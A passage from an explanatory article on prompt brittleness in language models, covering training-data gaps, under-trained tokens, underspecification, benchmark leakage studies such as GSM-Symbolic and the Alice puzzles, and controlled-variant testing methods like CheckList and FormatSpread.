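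Their unlikely prompts contained odd or shuffled words, not misspelled ones, so typos could have a different effect. But a model's tendency to favour common text should help it with many typos, since the writer usually meant the common word. Uneven frequency better explains brittleness to changes that also make the required reply unusual, such as a switch to a rare style of option label.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues later tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model with extra training in reasoning. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38.

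The effect of rare tasks shrank much more. Earlier models were far better at forming acronyms from the first letter of each word than from the second, while o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters. Differences reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when all the words in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version of some tasks, even when its accuracy was the same. GPT-4 and o1-preview are now old, so these results don't show how large the gaps are in current models.

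### Sentence patterns as shortcuts

Training data can also mislead a model about which features of a prompt matter. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data without being the reason it is right. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied one such cue, the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. If most questions of the form "Where is Paris located?" are about countries, a model might learn to associate that pattern with countries, whatever the words mean.

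To control the cue, the researchers built a training set of 21,606 examples from Wikipedia facts about places, people, organizations and creative works. Each kind of fact had its own sentence pattern, worded neutrally so that only the pattern indicated the subject area. For example, sentences linking a place to its country had the form "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]." The researchers then further trained three sizes of OLMo 2, an open model, on these sentences.

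In the tests, the models had to complete facts in five wordings. Each wording came in two forms, one with the pattern the model had seen for that subject area and one with a pattern from a different area. Each cell shows accuracy with the familiar pattern first, then with the other area's pattern.

| Wording | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 93% → 42% | 92% → 51% | 94% → 40% |
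| Synonyms | 91% → 40% | 91% → 43% | 93% → 42% |
| Antonyms | 90% → 41% | 90% → 49% | 93% → 56% |
| Random words | 24% → 25% | 22% → 27% | 13% → 24% |
| Paraphrase | 53% → 44% | 75% → 63% | 84% → 50% |

Putting the training wording into another area's pattern lowered accuracy by 41 to 54 points. Meaning also had little effect on the models' answers, since substituting antonyms barely lowered accuracy as long as the familiar pattern stayed in place. Using a larger model did not reduce the problem.

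The pattern wasn't enough on its own, though. When it was filled with random words, the models gave the expected answer only 13% to 24% of the time. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* that models often still gave the correct answer to complete nonsense, but that description fits the antonym prompts much better than the random-word prompts.

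The large drops partly reflect the neutral wording. Saying that a city "has an association with" something doesn't specify whether the answer should be its country, its continent or something else. In this dataset, the pattern was a useful clue to the kind of answer expected. Removing it may have taken away information the model needed, in which case the change wasn't strictly irrelevant. The experiment clearly shows that models can learn such a cue when it is in the training data, but the size of the effect may differ for questions that specify the kind of answer.

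Paraphrases of sentences in the familiar subject area are closer to an ordinary rewording. The smallest model scored 40 points lower on them than on the training wording, but the largest scored only 10 points lower.

Shaib and colleagues also looked for the shortcut in models they hadn't trained. They used tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instructions in which each task has a fixed set of templates. For one task, classifying the sentiment of tweets, they replaced words in the templates with synonyms and got these results.

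| Model | Templates counted as familiar | Templates counted as unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 85% | 48% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33% | 33% |

These drops are weaker evidence for the shortcut than they appear. Shaib and colleagues couldn't see which templates each model had learned for which task, so they counted a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording and unfamiliar if it didn't. A model that succeeds or fails with the original wording is likely to do the same with a synonym version. Any model that is sensitive to templates could therefore show a drop, whatever the cause.

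Some of the groups also seem to be small, since all four of Llama 4 Maverick's scores on the familiar sentiment templates are multiples of one sixth. Shaib and colleagues acknowledge that OLMo 2 is the only one of these models known to have trained on the data, and that they didn't test reasoning models.

### Tokens that training barely touched

Some gaps in coverage are visible inside the model. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so a string that is common in the tokenizer's text can become a token but hardly ever appear in the model's training data. For example, several long tokens in the tokenizer of StarCoder2, a code-generation model, came from a single document that repeated a piece of filler text.

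Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, developed a way to find these under-trained tokens. In most models, training text changes a token's vector only if the text contains that token. Otherwise the vector stays near its starting value, or shrinks towards zero if training includes weight decay, which gradually reduces a model's numbers. Land and Bartolo used such signs to select the 2% of tokens most likely to be under-trained. They then tested each one with repetitive prompts that should make a model very likely to produce it, and confirmed it as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%.

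Every model tested had some of these tokens, typically 0.1% to 1% of its vocabulary. The best evidence that missing training data cause the problem comes from models that share a tokenizer.

| Model | Tokenizer and training text | Confirmed under-trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Both from the same dataset | 10 |
| OLMo 1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's tokenizer, different training text | 178 |
| GPT-2 XL | Its own tokenizer | 67 |
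| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's tokenizer, different training text | 200 |

These models also differ in size and training method, so the text may not explain the whole difference. For OLMo, however, Land and Bartolo could count how often each token occurred in training, and the counts closely tracked the signs in the tokens' vectors.

Newer models still have trouble with some tokens. In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". GPT-5 and the open gpt-oss models share most of their vocabulary, so Finke inspected the open models' token vectors. About 936 of the 201,088 tokens (0.5%) had vectors short enough to suggest that they never appeared in training. But nearly all of these were reserved tokens and fragments of characters that don't occur in normal text.

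The strange tokens that Finke studied instead had unusually long vectors, which he couldn't fully explain, so too little training alone may not account for all of them. Frequency still seemed to matter. Among 50 Chinese tokens, the GPT models were better at identifying those with more search results on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a correlation of 0.45.

*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) describes a model that correctly explained "fort awesome" as an icon library but took "fortawesome" for a game about building forts. Without the space, the name is a single token that the model handles badly. When the researchers gave the model the same text as several smaller tokens, its answer was about the icon library again.

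They applied this repair to ten models, including several from 2026. They first tested whether each model could repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters. Between 12% and 20% of each vocabulary failed at least one test. This criterion is much broader than Land and Bartolo's, so the problem hasn't grown by that amount. For each failed token, they searched for other tokens that spell out the same text and work better. The replacements fixed an average of 85% of the failures without changing any model's parameters.

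Smaller pieces make spelling and counting easier, but that doesn't fully explain why the repair works, because it also fixed 82% of the tokens that a model couldn't repeat. It helped on practical tasks too. In five models, it raised accuracy on questions about things named by such tokens from 43.7% to 69.3%.

Splitting a correctly spelled word differently can also make a model fail. In an early attempt, Tang and colleagues removed the tokenizer rules that produce the bad tokens. One of these rules built "rastructure", which the tokenizer also needed as a step towards "Infrastructure". Without that rule, the correctly spelled word reached the model as three tokens and failed the tests. Of the tokens that had passed before, 9.7% now failed in Llama 3.1 8B and 6.5% in Qwen3.8 27B. This supports Liu and Chu's suggestion that typos do damage partly by breaking words into unfamiliar tokens.

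Under-trained tokens are the clearest case of missing coverage, but they can explain only a small part of brittleness. They are rare in most text, though a product name or code may contain one. Line breaks, commas and question marks are among the most common tokens in any training set, yet swapping one for another still changed accuracy by many percentage points.

### What more varied data would change

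Gaps in training data are one possible cause of brittleness. The training objective, the model's design and uncertainty about the answer could each also make a model change its answer when an irrelevant part of the input changes. These explanations lead to different expectations about what would happen if developers added more varied training data.

| Explanation | Expected effect of more varied data |
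|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Flips become rarer for the kinds of change in the new data and for similar ones, but not for others. |
| Training objective | Flips become rarer only if the new data pair varied prompts with the same correct answer. The pull towards common answers remains. |
| Architecture and tokenizer | Flips become rarer, but irrelevant text still shifts the model's numbers and badly split words still cause errors. |
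| Uncertainty about the answer | Flips continue on questions the model can't answer, however many phrasings it has seen. |

Sentence-pattern shortcuts are a case of missing coverage, because they arise when a subject area appears in only one sentence pattern in the data. More varied patterns would break the link between pattern and subject area. According to Zewe, the researchers see this as a possible remedy, but they didn't test it.

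McCoy and colleagues emphasize the training objective. Models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text, so they favour likely text even when a task has a single correct answer. Learning to predict text well might also make a model react to irrelevant details. If badly spelled questions on the internet are followed by worse answers, a model predicts that text better by giving the correct answer a lower probability after a typo. Training on more text of the same kind would strengthen this sensitivity to typos.

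However, the effects of the training objective are hard to separate from those of the data. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to how likely a sequence of words is. They also expect any system that learns from statistics to do worse on rare tasks. Training with a different objective on equally uneven data might therefore leave similar gaps.

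The argument for an architectural cause is that attention weights are never exactly zero, so unrelated text always takes some weight away from the question. Training can make that share very small. Mixing in every token therefore makes brittleness possible, but training affects how much appears.

The tokenizer is a stronger rival explanation, since Tang and colleagues repaired most of the failed tokens without any new training. But their replacements used only tokens that had passed all three tests, so they relied on what the model had already learned about those tokens. How the tokenizer splits a word determines which parts of its training a model can apply to it, so bad splits and missing data are parts of the same problem. Developers can also vary the splits during training with BPE-dropout, which randomly breaks words into different tokens and so adds variety without adding text.

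Uncertainty about the answer would explain why flips are more common on hard questions, as they were for Gemma 2 9B on GPQA Diamond. In *Mapping from Meaning* (2025), sampling answers to several paraphrases of a question improved calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. Disagreement between the answers therefore probably carries some information about what the model doesn't know.

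But uncertainty can't be the whole cause either, because GPT-5.4's inconsistency on the original questions only weakly predicted which answers unrelated text would change. *Mapping from Meaning* also found that models post-trained on human feedback were particularly sensitive to the prompt. In OLMo 3, instability rose during post-training while accuracy changed only modestly. If not knowing the answer were the main cause, we wouldn't expect sensitivity to rise while knowledge stayed about the same.

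Developers could separate uncertainty from the other causes by testing a model on questions it always answers correctly in a standard format. The model evidently has the facts it needs for those questions, so wrong answers in other formats must have a different cause. If training on varied prompts then removed these errors, the improvement couldn't come from newly learned facts.

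## Why validation data miss the gaps

Developers usually look for gaps by scoring a model on held-out data. A high score can hide gaps for four reasons: held-out data contain the same shortcuts as the training data, models with equal scores can behave differently on other data, a test of ordinary size may miss rare failures, and repeated use of a benchmark inflates its scores.

### Shared origin

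Standard test sets in language processing come from the same process as the training sets, as McCoy, Min and Linzen point out in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). If a shallow rule works on the training examples because of a bias in how people collected them, it also works on the test examples.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an image model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The held-out photographs contained the same ink, so a model that ignored it would probably have scored lower on them. In practice, the model would be used during diagnosis, on lesions that no doctor had marked yet.

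The same thing can happen with prompt formats. In an invented example, 99% of a dataset's questions separate the options with line breaks and 1% with commas, but 30% of users type commas.

| | Steady model | Brittle model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with line breaks | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with commas | 90% | 30% |
| Accuracy on held-out data | 90% | 89.4% |
| Accuracy in use | 90% | 72% |

The brittle model's held-out score is 0.99 × 90 + 0.01 × 30 = 89.4%, but its accuracy in use is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = 72%. On a test of 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of about one point, so the 0.6-point gap between the models would be too small to distinguish from noise. A larger held-out set would measure the 89.4% more precisely but would not bring it closer to 72%. Scoring the comma questions separately could expose the problem, but a set of 1,000 would contain only about ten of them,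 and someone would have to think of checking them.

### Underspecification

D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained in the same way on the same data often behave very differently on other data, so shortcuts in the training data can't explain all of their defects. They call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details of training then determine which of these models a developer gets.

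Validating a model on held-out data from the same source as its training data repeats the check that training already made, so it can't show whether the model learned the solution you wanted. Similarly, many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10, and checking a pair against that equation again can't show whether it is the right pair.

*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The copies differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting values and the order of the training examples. Their accuracy was practically equal on ordinary held-out photographs but varied by orders of magnitude more on some sets of corrupted photographs. The corruptions included motion blur and coarse pixels, which are similar to irrelevant changes to a prompt. A copy's accuracy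 on one kind of corruption also poorly predicted its accuracy on another.

McCoy and colleagues ran a similar experiment on BERT, a Google language model from 2018. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained BERT on MNLI's sentence pairs, which are labeled "implies", "contradicts" or "neither". The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the final layer, which picks the label.

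On 9,815 held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the sentence pairs.

The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that test grammar. In the simplest case, a model has to recognize that "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on this kind of pair ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. The table gives the results for all five kinds of pair in which the second sentence reuses words from the first but doesn't follow from it.

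| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| The actors saw the author who the judge advised. | The author saw the judge. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. | The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
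| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

Guessing would score 50% here, because HANS counts "contradicts" and "neither" as one answer. Scores near zero suggest that a copy was following the rule that the first sentence implies the second if it contains all the second sentence's words. On pairs where this rule gives the right answer, the copies averaged 96%. All the copies scored about the same on MNLI, so those scores didn't show which ones relied more heavily on the rule.

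In the last row, by contrast, all 100 copies failed on nearly every passive sentence, so this looks like a defect that the training data or BERT itself made very likely. Only the other four rows, where the outcome depended on the seed, are clear evidence of underspecification.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* describes a follow-up on the same copies.

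The follow-up, which that 2023 paper summarizes, tested whether researchers could gradually change one copy's parameters into another's without performance becoming much worse along the way. They could when both copies used the word-overlap rule or both used grammar, but not when the copies came from different groups. Training had therefore produced separate solutions, not better and worse versions of one solution.

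These experiments are old and don't measure brittleness in current language models. Swapping the doctor and the lawyer changes the meaning, so the BERT copies were giving the same answer when they should have changed it. Training 100 copies of a leading model today would also cost far too much, so the effect of the seed on such models is largely unknown. As with BERT, though, a developer can't tell from a held-out score which of several equally good solutions a model has learned.

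### Rare failures and the rule of three

Even a test that perfectly resembles real use can miss a failure because the failure is rare. Suppose a model fails in a share p of uses. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

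p ≈ 3 / n

According to the rule of three, if the true failure rate were above 3/n, n tests would all pass less than 5% of the time.

| Tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in ten million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 14,000 (about the size of MMLU) | 0.021% | 2,100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 10 |

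The bound is an upper limit, so the true rate may be much lower or even zero. A single failure in n tests raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Every model makes some errors on a hard benchmark, but a developer can apply the rule to one kind of failure, such as flips on questions that the model answers correctly in their usual form.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent, that the scoring catches every failure, and that the model and its settings stay the same after the test. If 1,000 tests consist of 100 questions in ten variants each, and a model tends to pass or fail all ten variants of a question together, the tests provide little more information than 100 independent ones, and the bound rises towards 3%. A judge that misses half of the failures doubles the bound.

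Above all, the tests have to resemble use. As D'Amour and colleagues explain, a held-out test supports a guarantee only about future data from the same distribution. Suppose 5% of real prompts have a format that never appears in the 1,000 tests. The tests then put no limit on failures in that format, and the bound for all prompts becomes

0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.3%

That allows about 530,000 failures in ten million uses, instead of 30,000. Even three million tests without the format, with no failures, would only lower the bound to 5%. The model is unlikely to fail on every prompt with the format, but even a 10% failure rate on those prompts would cause 50,000 failures.

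### Reuse and leakage

The rule of three also assumes that nobody picked the model because it passed these particular tests. In practice, developers try many models and prompts on the same validation set and keep the best. Suppose 20 versions of a model all have a true accuracy of 80%. On 1,000 questions, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest score will average about 82.4%, but the version that earned it will still average 80% on new questions. Real versions share many mistakes, so the inflation is usually smaller.

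*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) shows that choosing a training run by its validation score can improve test results very little. The researchers trained the smaller version of BERT 1,000 times to recognize paraphrases. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores did only 0.09% better than average on the test set. Validation scores were more informative for the larger version of BERT, whose runs differed more in real quality.

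Many benchmark questions are public, so they can also leak into training data. A model may then score well on those questions because it has seen them before. Researchers test for this by changing details that a memorized answer would depend on, such as names or numbers, while keeping the method of solution the same. Changing the numbers alters the correct answer, so it isn't strictly an irrelevant change, but a model that has learned the method should still be able to solve the problem.

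### The Alice in Wonderland problems

*Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) used a short puzzle of this kind. Alice has some brothers and some sisters, and the model has to say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is one more than the number of Alice's sisters, because Alice is his sister too. The four versions of the puzzle differed only in the numbers, none of which was above seven.

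In 60 attempts at each version of the puzzle, GPT-4, a model from 2023, was right almost every time on one version and wrong almost every time on another. Chance can't explain a difference that large over so many attempts, and the model's 48% average doesn't show it. Models that failed the puzzle could still answer easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are, so they could handle the numbers and the family relations separately.

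Models trained to reason at length did better on average but still varied. The researchers tested them on AIW Friends, a version about male and female friends that was less likely to have leaked. The table compares it with two competition mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | AIW Friends |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B | 64.7% | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 97.3% | 58.8% |
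| R1-Distill Llama 70B | 70.0% | 94.5% | 53.7% |
| OpenThoughts3 7B | 69.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% |
| R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The two R1-Distill models were trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. Their scores were almost equal on MATH-500 but 53 points apart on the puzzle. *OpenThoughts* (2025) also reports large swings between versions of AIW Friends for models trained this way, although 32-billion-parameter reasoning models far outperformed the largest conventional ones.

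Some evidence suggests leakage. Nezhurina and colleagues published the original puzzle in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released that June, solved it nearly every time, even when Bob replaced Alice, but did badly on a closely related, then-unpublished version with both characters. To see whether leakage could produce this pattern, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original puzzle. Its accuracy on most versions of that puzzle rose from near 0 to near 100%, but it still failed the one with both characters. Leakage could therefore explain Claude's results, but the experiment doesn't establish that it did, and the puzzle had only a month to reach the training data.

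The puzzles are also a narrow test, as Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge, because they use only a few sets of numbers in a few similar stories. Two OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini, averaged above 70% on the harder puzzles and varied only a little, though the researchers couldn't rule out leakage there either. The newest models they tested are from 2025, so the results don't show how models released in 2026 would do.

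### GSM-Symbolic

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) applied the same idea to 100 GSM8K questions. It turned each question into a template and generated 50 versions with new names and numbers.

| Model | Original 100 questions | Average over the new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |
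| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |

The researchers found that 21 of 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions, and suggest that some of the originals had leaked into the training data. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing the numbers.

Several problems weaken this evidence. In the full results, the base and post-trained models in each of five pairs have identical scores and standard deviations on the new versions, probably because of a copying error. Chance could also explain much of the variation in accuracy across the 50 sets that Mirzadeh and colleagues stress, which was about 15 points for Phi-3.5-mini. Each set has only 100 questions, so the accuracy of a model with an 82.1% chance of solving each question would vary between sets with a standard deviation of 3.8 points. The measured standard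 deviation was 3.4 points.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open-weight models. They used a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty:

log odds of a correct answer = baseline for the question + effect of the new version

The effect was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models. The new versions also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. To allow for this, Długosz and colleagues added up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in each question, so that 44 and 58 count as 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.4. After they controlled for this measure, the effect remained significant for only four models. The other 16 may still have been affected, because a comparison with just 100 originals can easily miss a drop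 of a few points. But the drops could be due to harder arithmetic rather than leakage.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell most when they added a clause that seemed relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of them are smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. With such clauses added, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

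*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a forum post, repeated this experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model from early 2026. The original clauses weren't public, so Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. Accuracy fell about as much as in the original experiment. GPT-5.5 then checked whether each clause was irrelevant and kept only 117 of 945. It rejected, for example, a note that some of a player's three-point baskets were later ruled to be two-pointers. On the remaining questions, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

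The post concludes that the 2024 findings no longer describe leading models. But GPT-4o, which was in the original study, also showed no clear drop in accuracy with the checked clauses, so ambiguous wording may also explain much of the 2024 result. The check was uncertain, since a second model kept 36% of the clauses while the first kept 12%, and filtering may have left unusually easy ones. The post only compares questions with and without an added clause, so it doesn't show whether changing the numbers still lowers a 2026 model's accuracy.

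### What a validation score can establish

A validation score is still a good estimate of average accuracy on inputs like those in the test, if the questions are new to the model and nobody has tuned the model to them. It can show that a model is too weak for a task and help compare two models for a use that the test represents well. D'Amour and Heller recommend adding stress tests, which directly check required behaviour, such as steady performance on images from a new camera.

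Failures already found in other models are a poor basis for such a test, because models fail on different inputs. Knowing which questions made-up words disturbed in one model was almost no help in predicting which ones they would disturb in another. Even copies of BERT with the same training data differed in where they failed.

The causes also differ. Długosz and colleagues retested their eight affected models with four other prompt formats. In five models, the drop was no longer significant with any of the new formats. In Phi-2, the drop persisted when the model wrote its solution in ordinary language but not when it wrote code for a computer to run, which suggests that weak arithmetic was the cause.

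Newer models show equally varied failures under more extreme changes. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition problems in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag, and told the models how to decode them. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts, while open-weight models tried to solve them and lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Prompts that Claude refuses would therefore be of little use for finding the open-weight models' errors.

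Once developers train on a list of known failures, the list also becomes a worse test for related failures. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, learned the original Alice puzzle but not the version with Bob. Developers can use such a list to check that an old failure hasn't returned, but to find a new model's failures, they need to run a new search on that model.

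## Testing with controlled variants of each prompt

Held-out data tests a prompt format only as often as that format appears in the data. A controlled test presents the same questions in each format, so the results on each question can be compared across formats.

### The test step by step

1. State which changes must not matter for the task. Typos belong on the list for a science exam but not for a proofreading task.
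2. Generate variants of each question. A short program can swap letters or separators, while rewording takes a person or a language model.
3. Check that each variant keeps the correct answer and the information needed to reach it.
4. Run every variant several times, including the clean prompt, which gives the noise floor.
5. Score each reply by its meaning, so that "B" and "It's Mercury" both count as correct.
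6. Compare the results question by question.

Brittlebench offers precautions for the third step. Its typo program leaves equations unchanged, since changing a symbol could change the problem. Romanou and colleagues added deliberately poor paraphrases to the sample that people rated, making up about 5% of it, to check that the raters would mark them down. They also compared embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) of the original and altered questions and found an average similarity of 0.962 out of a maximum of 1. This is weaker evidence than the human check, because deleting "to" from "the price rose to 20 dollars" changes the meaning but would probably barely change the embedding. The people who check the variants also shouldn't know which ones the model failed, or they may look harder for faults in those.

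The last step matters because average scores don't show which answers changed. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly when they are clean and 780 when they contain typos. If those scores came from two separate groups of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.8 percentage points, so a 2-point drop could easily be chance. With the same questions in both conditions, a tester can count how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many changed from wrong to right.

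| | Correct only when clean | Correct only with typos | Total flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Model B | 120 | 100 | 220 |

McNemar's test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. Chance alone rarely gives a result above 2. The result is 20 / √40 = 3.2 for model A, so typos clearly lowered its accuracy, but only 20 / √220 = 1.3 for model B, whose drop may be chance. Model B still changed far more answers, so it is the more brittle of the two unless its noise floor is also much higher.

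### Edits that should and should not change the answer

The approach comes from software engineering, where metamorphic tests check how a program's output responds to a change in its input. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought it to language processing with a method called CheckList. Its invariance tests apply a change that shouldn't matter and count how often the model's prediction changes. These tests don't require correct answers, so a tester can use unlabelled text.

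Ribeiro and colleagues used tweets to airlines to test three commercial services that judge whether a text is positive, negative or neutral. The table gives the services' failure rates from late 2019.

| Change | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Random link or username added | 9.6% | 13.4% | 24.8% |
| Place name replaced | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |

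CheckList also includes directional tests, in which the output may change only in one direction. For example, adding "You are lame." to a tweet should never make the predicted sentiment more positive, but Google's service failed 34.6% of the tests that added negative phrases.

A contrast set tests whether a model changes its answer when it should. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to test examples that usually changed the correct answer. In one sentence, a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut". Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order of the two events. A model passes only if it answers every example in the set correctly. Across ten datasets, scores on the edited examples were up to 25% lower than on the originals.

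Testing needs both kinds of edit because each catches a failure that the other misses. The program that always answers "B" passes any invariance test that leaves the options in place, but it fails when "closest to" becomes "farthest from", since the correct option is then Mars. A model that handles "closest" and "farthest" correctly may still fail when "planet" becomes "plnaet".

A program can generate thousands of typos, but an edit that changes the answer usually requires a person who can work out the new answer. Gardner and colleagues estimate that 1,000 contrast set examples take one person about a week, though this varied a lot between datasets. They also point out that contrast sets can reveal failures but can't show that a model has none, since it may still go wrong on a similar example that nobody wrote. The same is true of invariance tests, so the choice of variants determines much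 of what a test can find.

### Searching the space of formats

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) built their FormatSpread method on a grammar, a set of rules that generates plausible prompt layouts. A basic field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Connectors such as line breaks join the fields. For lists of options, the grammar also varies the numbering and the brackets, as in "(A)", "[A]" or "(I)".

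Two formats are equivalent if they have the same structure and the same descriptors, ignoring capitalization. Extra rules exclude odd layouts, such as one with line breaks inside the fields but none between them. If two separators match in the original prompt, they must change together.

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 runs. FormatSpread reduces this by treating the search as a bandit problem, named after slot machines. A gambler faces many machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one in a limited number of plays. Here each format is a machine and its payout is its accuracy. The search uses Thompson sampling:

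1. The program gives each format a probability distribution over its possible accuracy.
2. It draws one value at random from each distribution and selects the format with the highest draw.
3. It tests that format on a small batch of new questions, such as 20, and updates the distribution.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has used half the budget.
5. It spends the other half searching for the worst format in the same way, selecting the lowest draw each time.

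Suppose a format answers 14 of its first 20 questions correctly. If the program started by treating every accuracy as equally likely, its estimate is 68%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. After 140 correct answers out of 200, the estimate is 70%, with a standard deviation of about 3 points. A format that does badly early on rarely gets the highest draw, so the program rarely tests it again when searching for the best format.

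Thompson sampling came within 1 point of the true spread on average with 51,200 runs, or 16% of the full number. Dividing the same number of runs equally among the formats came within 4 points. For this comparison, Sclar and colleagues rescored the chosen formats on all the data, so luck in a small batch couldn't inflate the result.

A simpler search might start with one format and improve it through small changes, but that works only if similar formats have similar accuracy. Sclar and colleagues made two small changes in a row to many formats and checked whether accuracy moved in the same direction both times. It did in about 33% of cases, the rate expected if the three accuracies were in random order.

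"Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design" measures how much accuracy changes with prompt format, using models from 2022 and 2023 on 53 classification tasks. Its best-known result is a spread of 76 points between the best and worst formats for Llama 2 13B. That was an extreme case, since the median spread was 7.5 points with only ten random formats per task. A search over 320 formats gave a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6 for Llama 2 70B, and a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2 for GPT-3.5.

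In one task, a model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype. Removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing would score about 25%, so the colons probably made the model favour a wrong label rather than leaving it unable to read the passage. Most of these figures come from scoring by option probabilities, which Hua and colleagues later found to exaggerate brittleness. Matching the start of the written reply gave even larger spreads, but that method is also rigid. The 76-point figure therefore reflects old models and strict scoring, and is weak evidence of how much a current model's answers would vary.

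### Covering every pair of choices

FormatSpread looks for the best and worst formats, but a tester may instead want to be sure that no common combination has gone untested. A pairwise covering design is a set of tests in which every pair of choices appears at least once. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) gives an example from software testing with four factors that have 3, 3, 2 and 2 possible values. Nine tests cover every pair, whereas testing every combination would take 36. Here is a design of that size for the planet question.

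| Test | Separator | Capitals in the question | Labels | Spaces after the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Line break | Normal | "A)" | One |
| 2 | Line break | All lower case | "1)" | Two |
| 3 | Line break | All upper case | "1)" | Two |
| 4 | Comma | Normal | "1)" | Two |
| 5 | Comma | All lower case | "1)" | One |
| 6 | Comma | All upper case | "A)" | Two |
| 7 | Semicolon | Normal | "1)" | Two |
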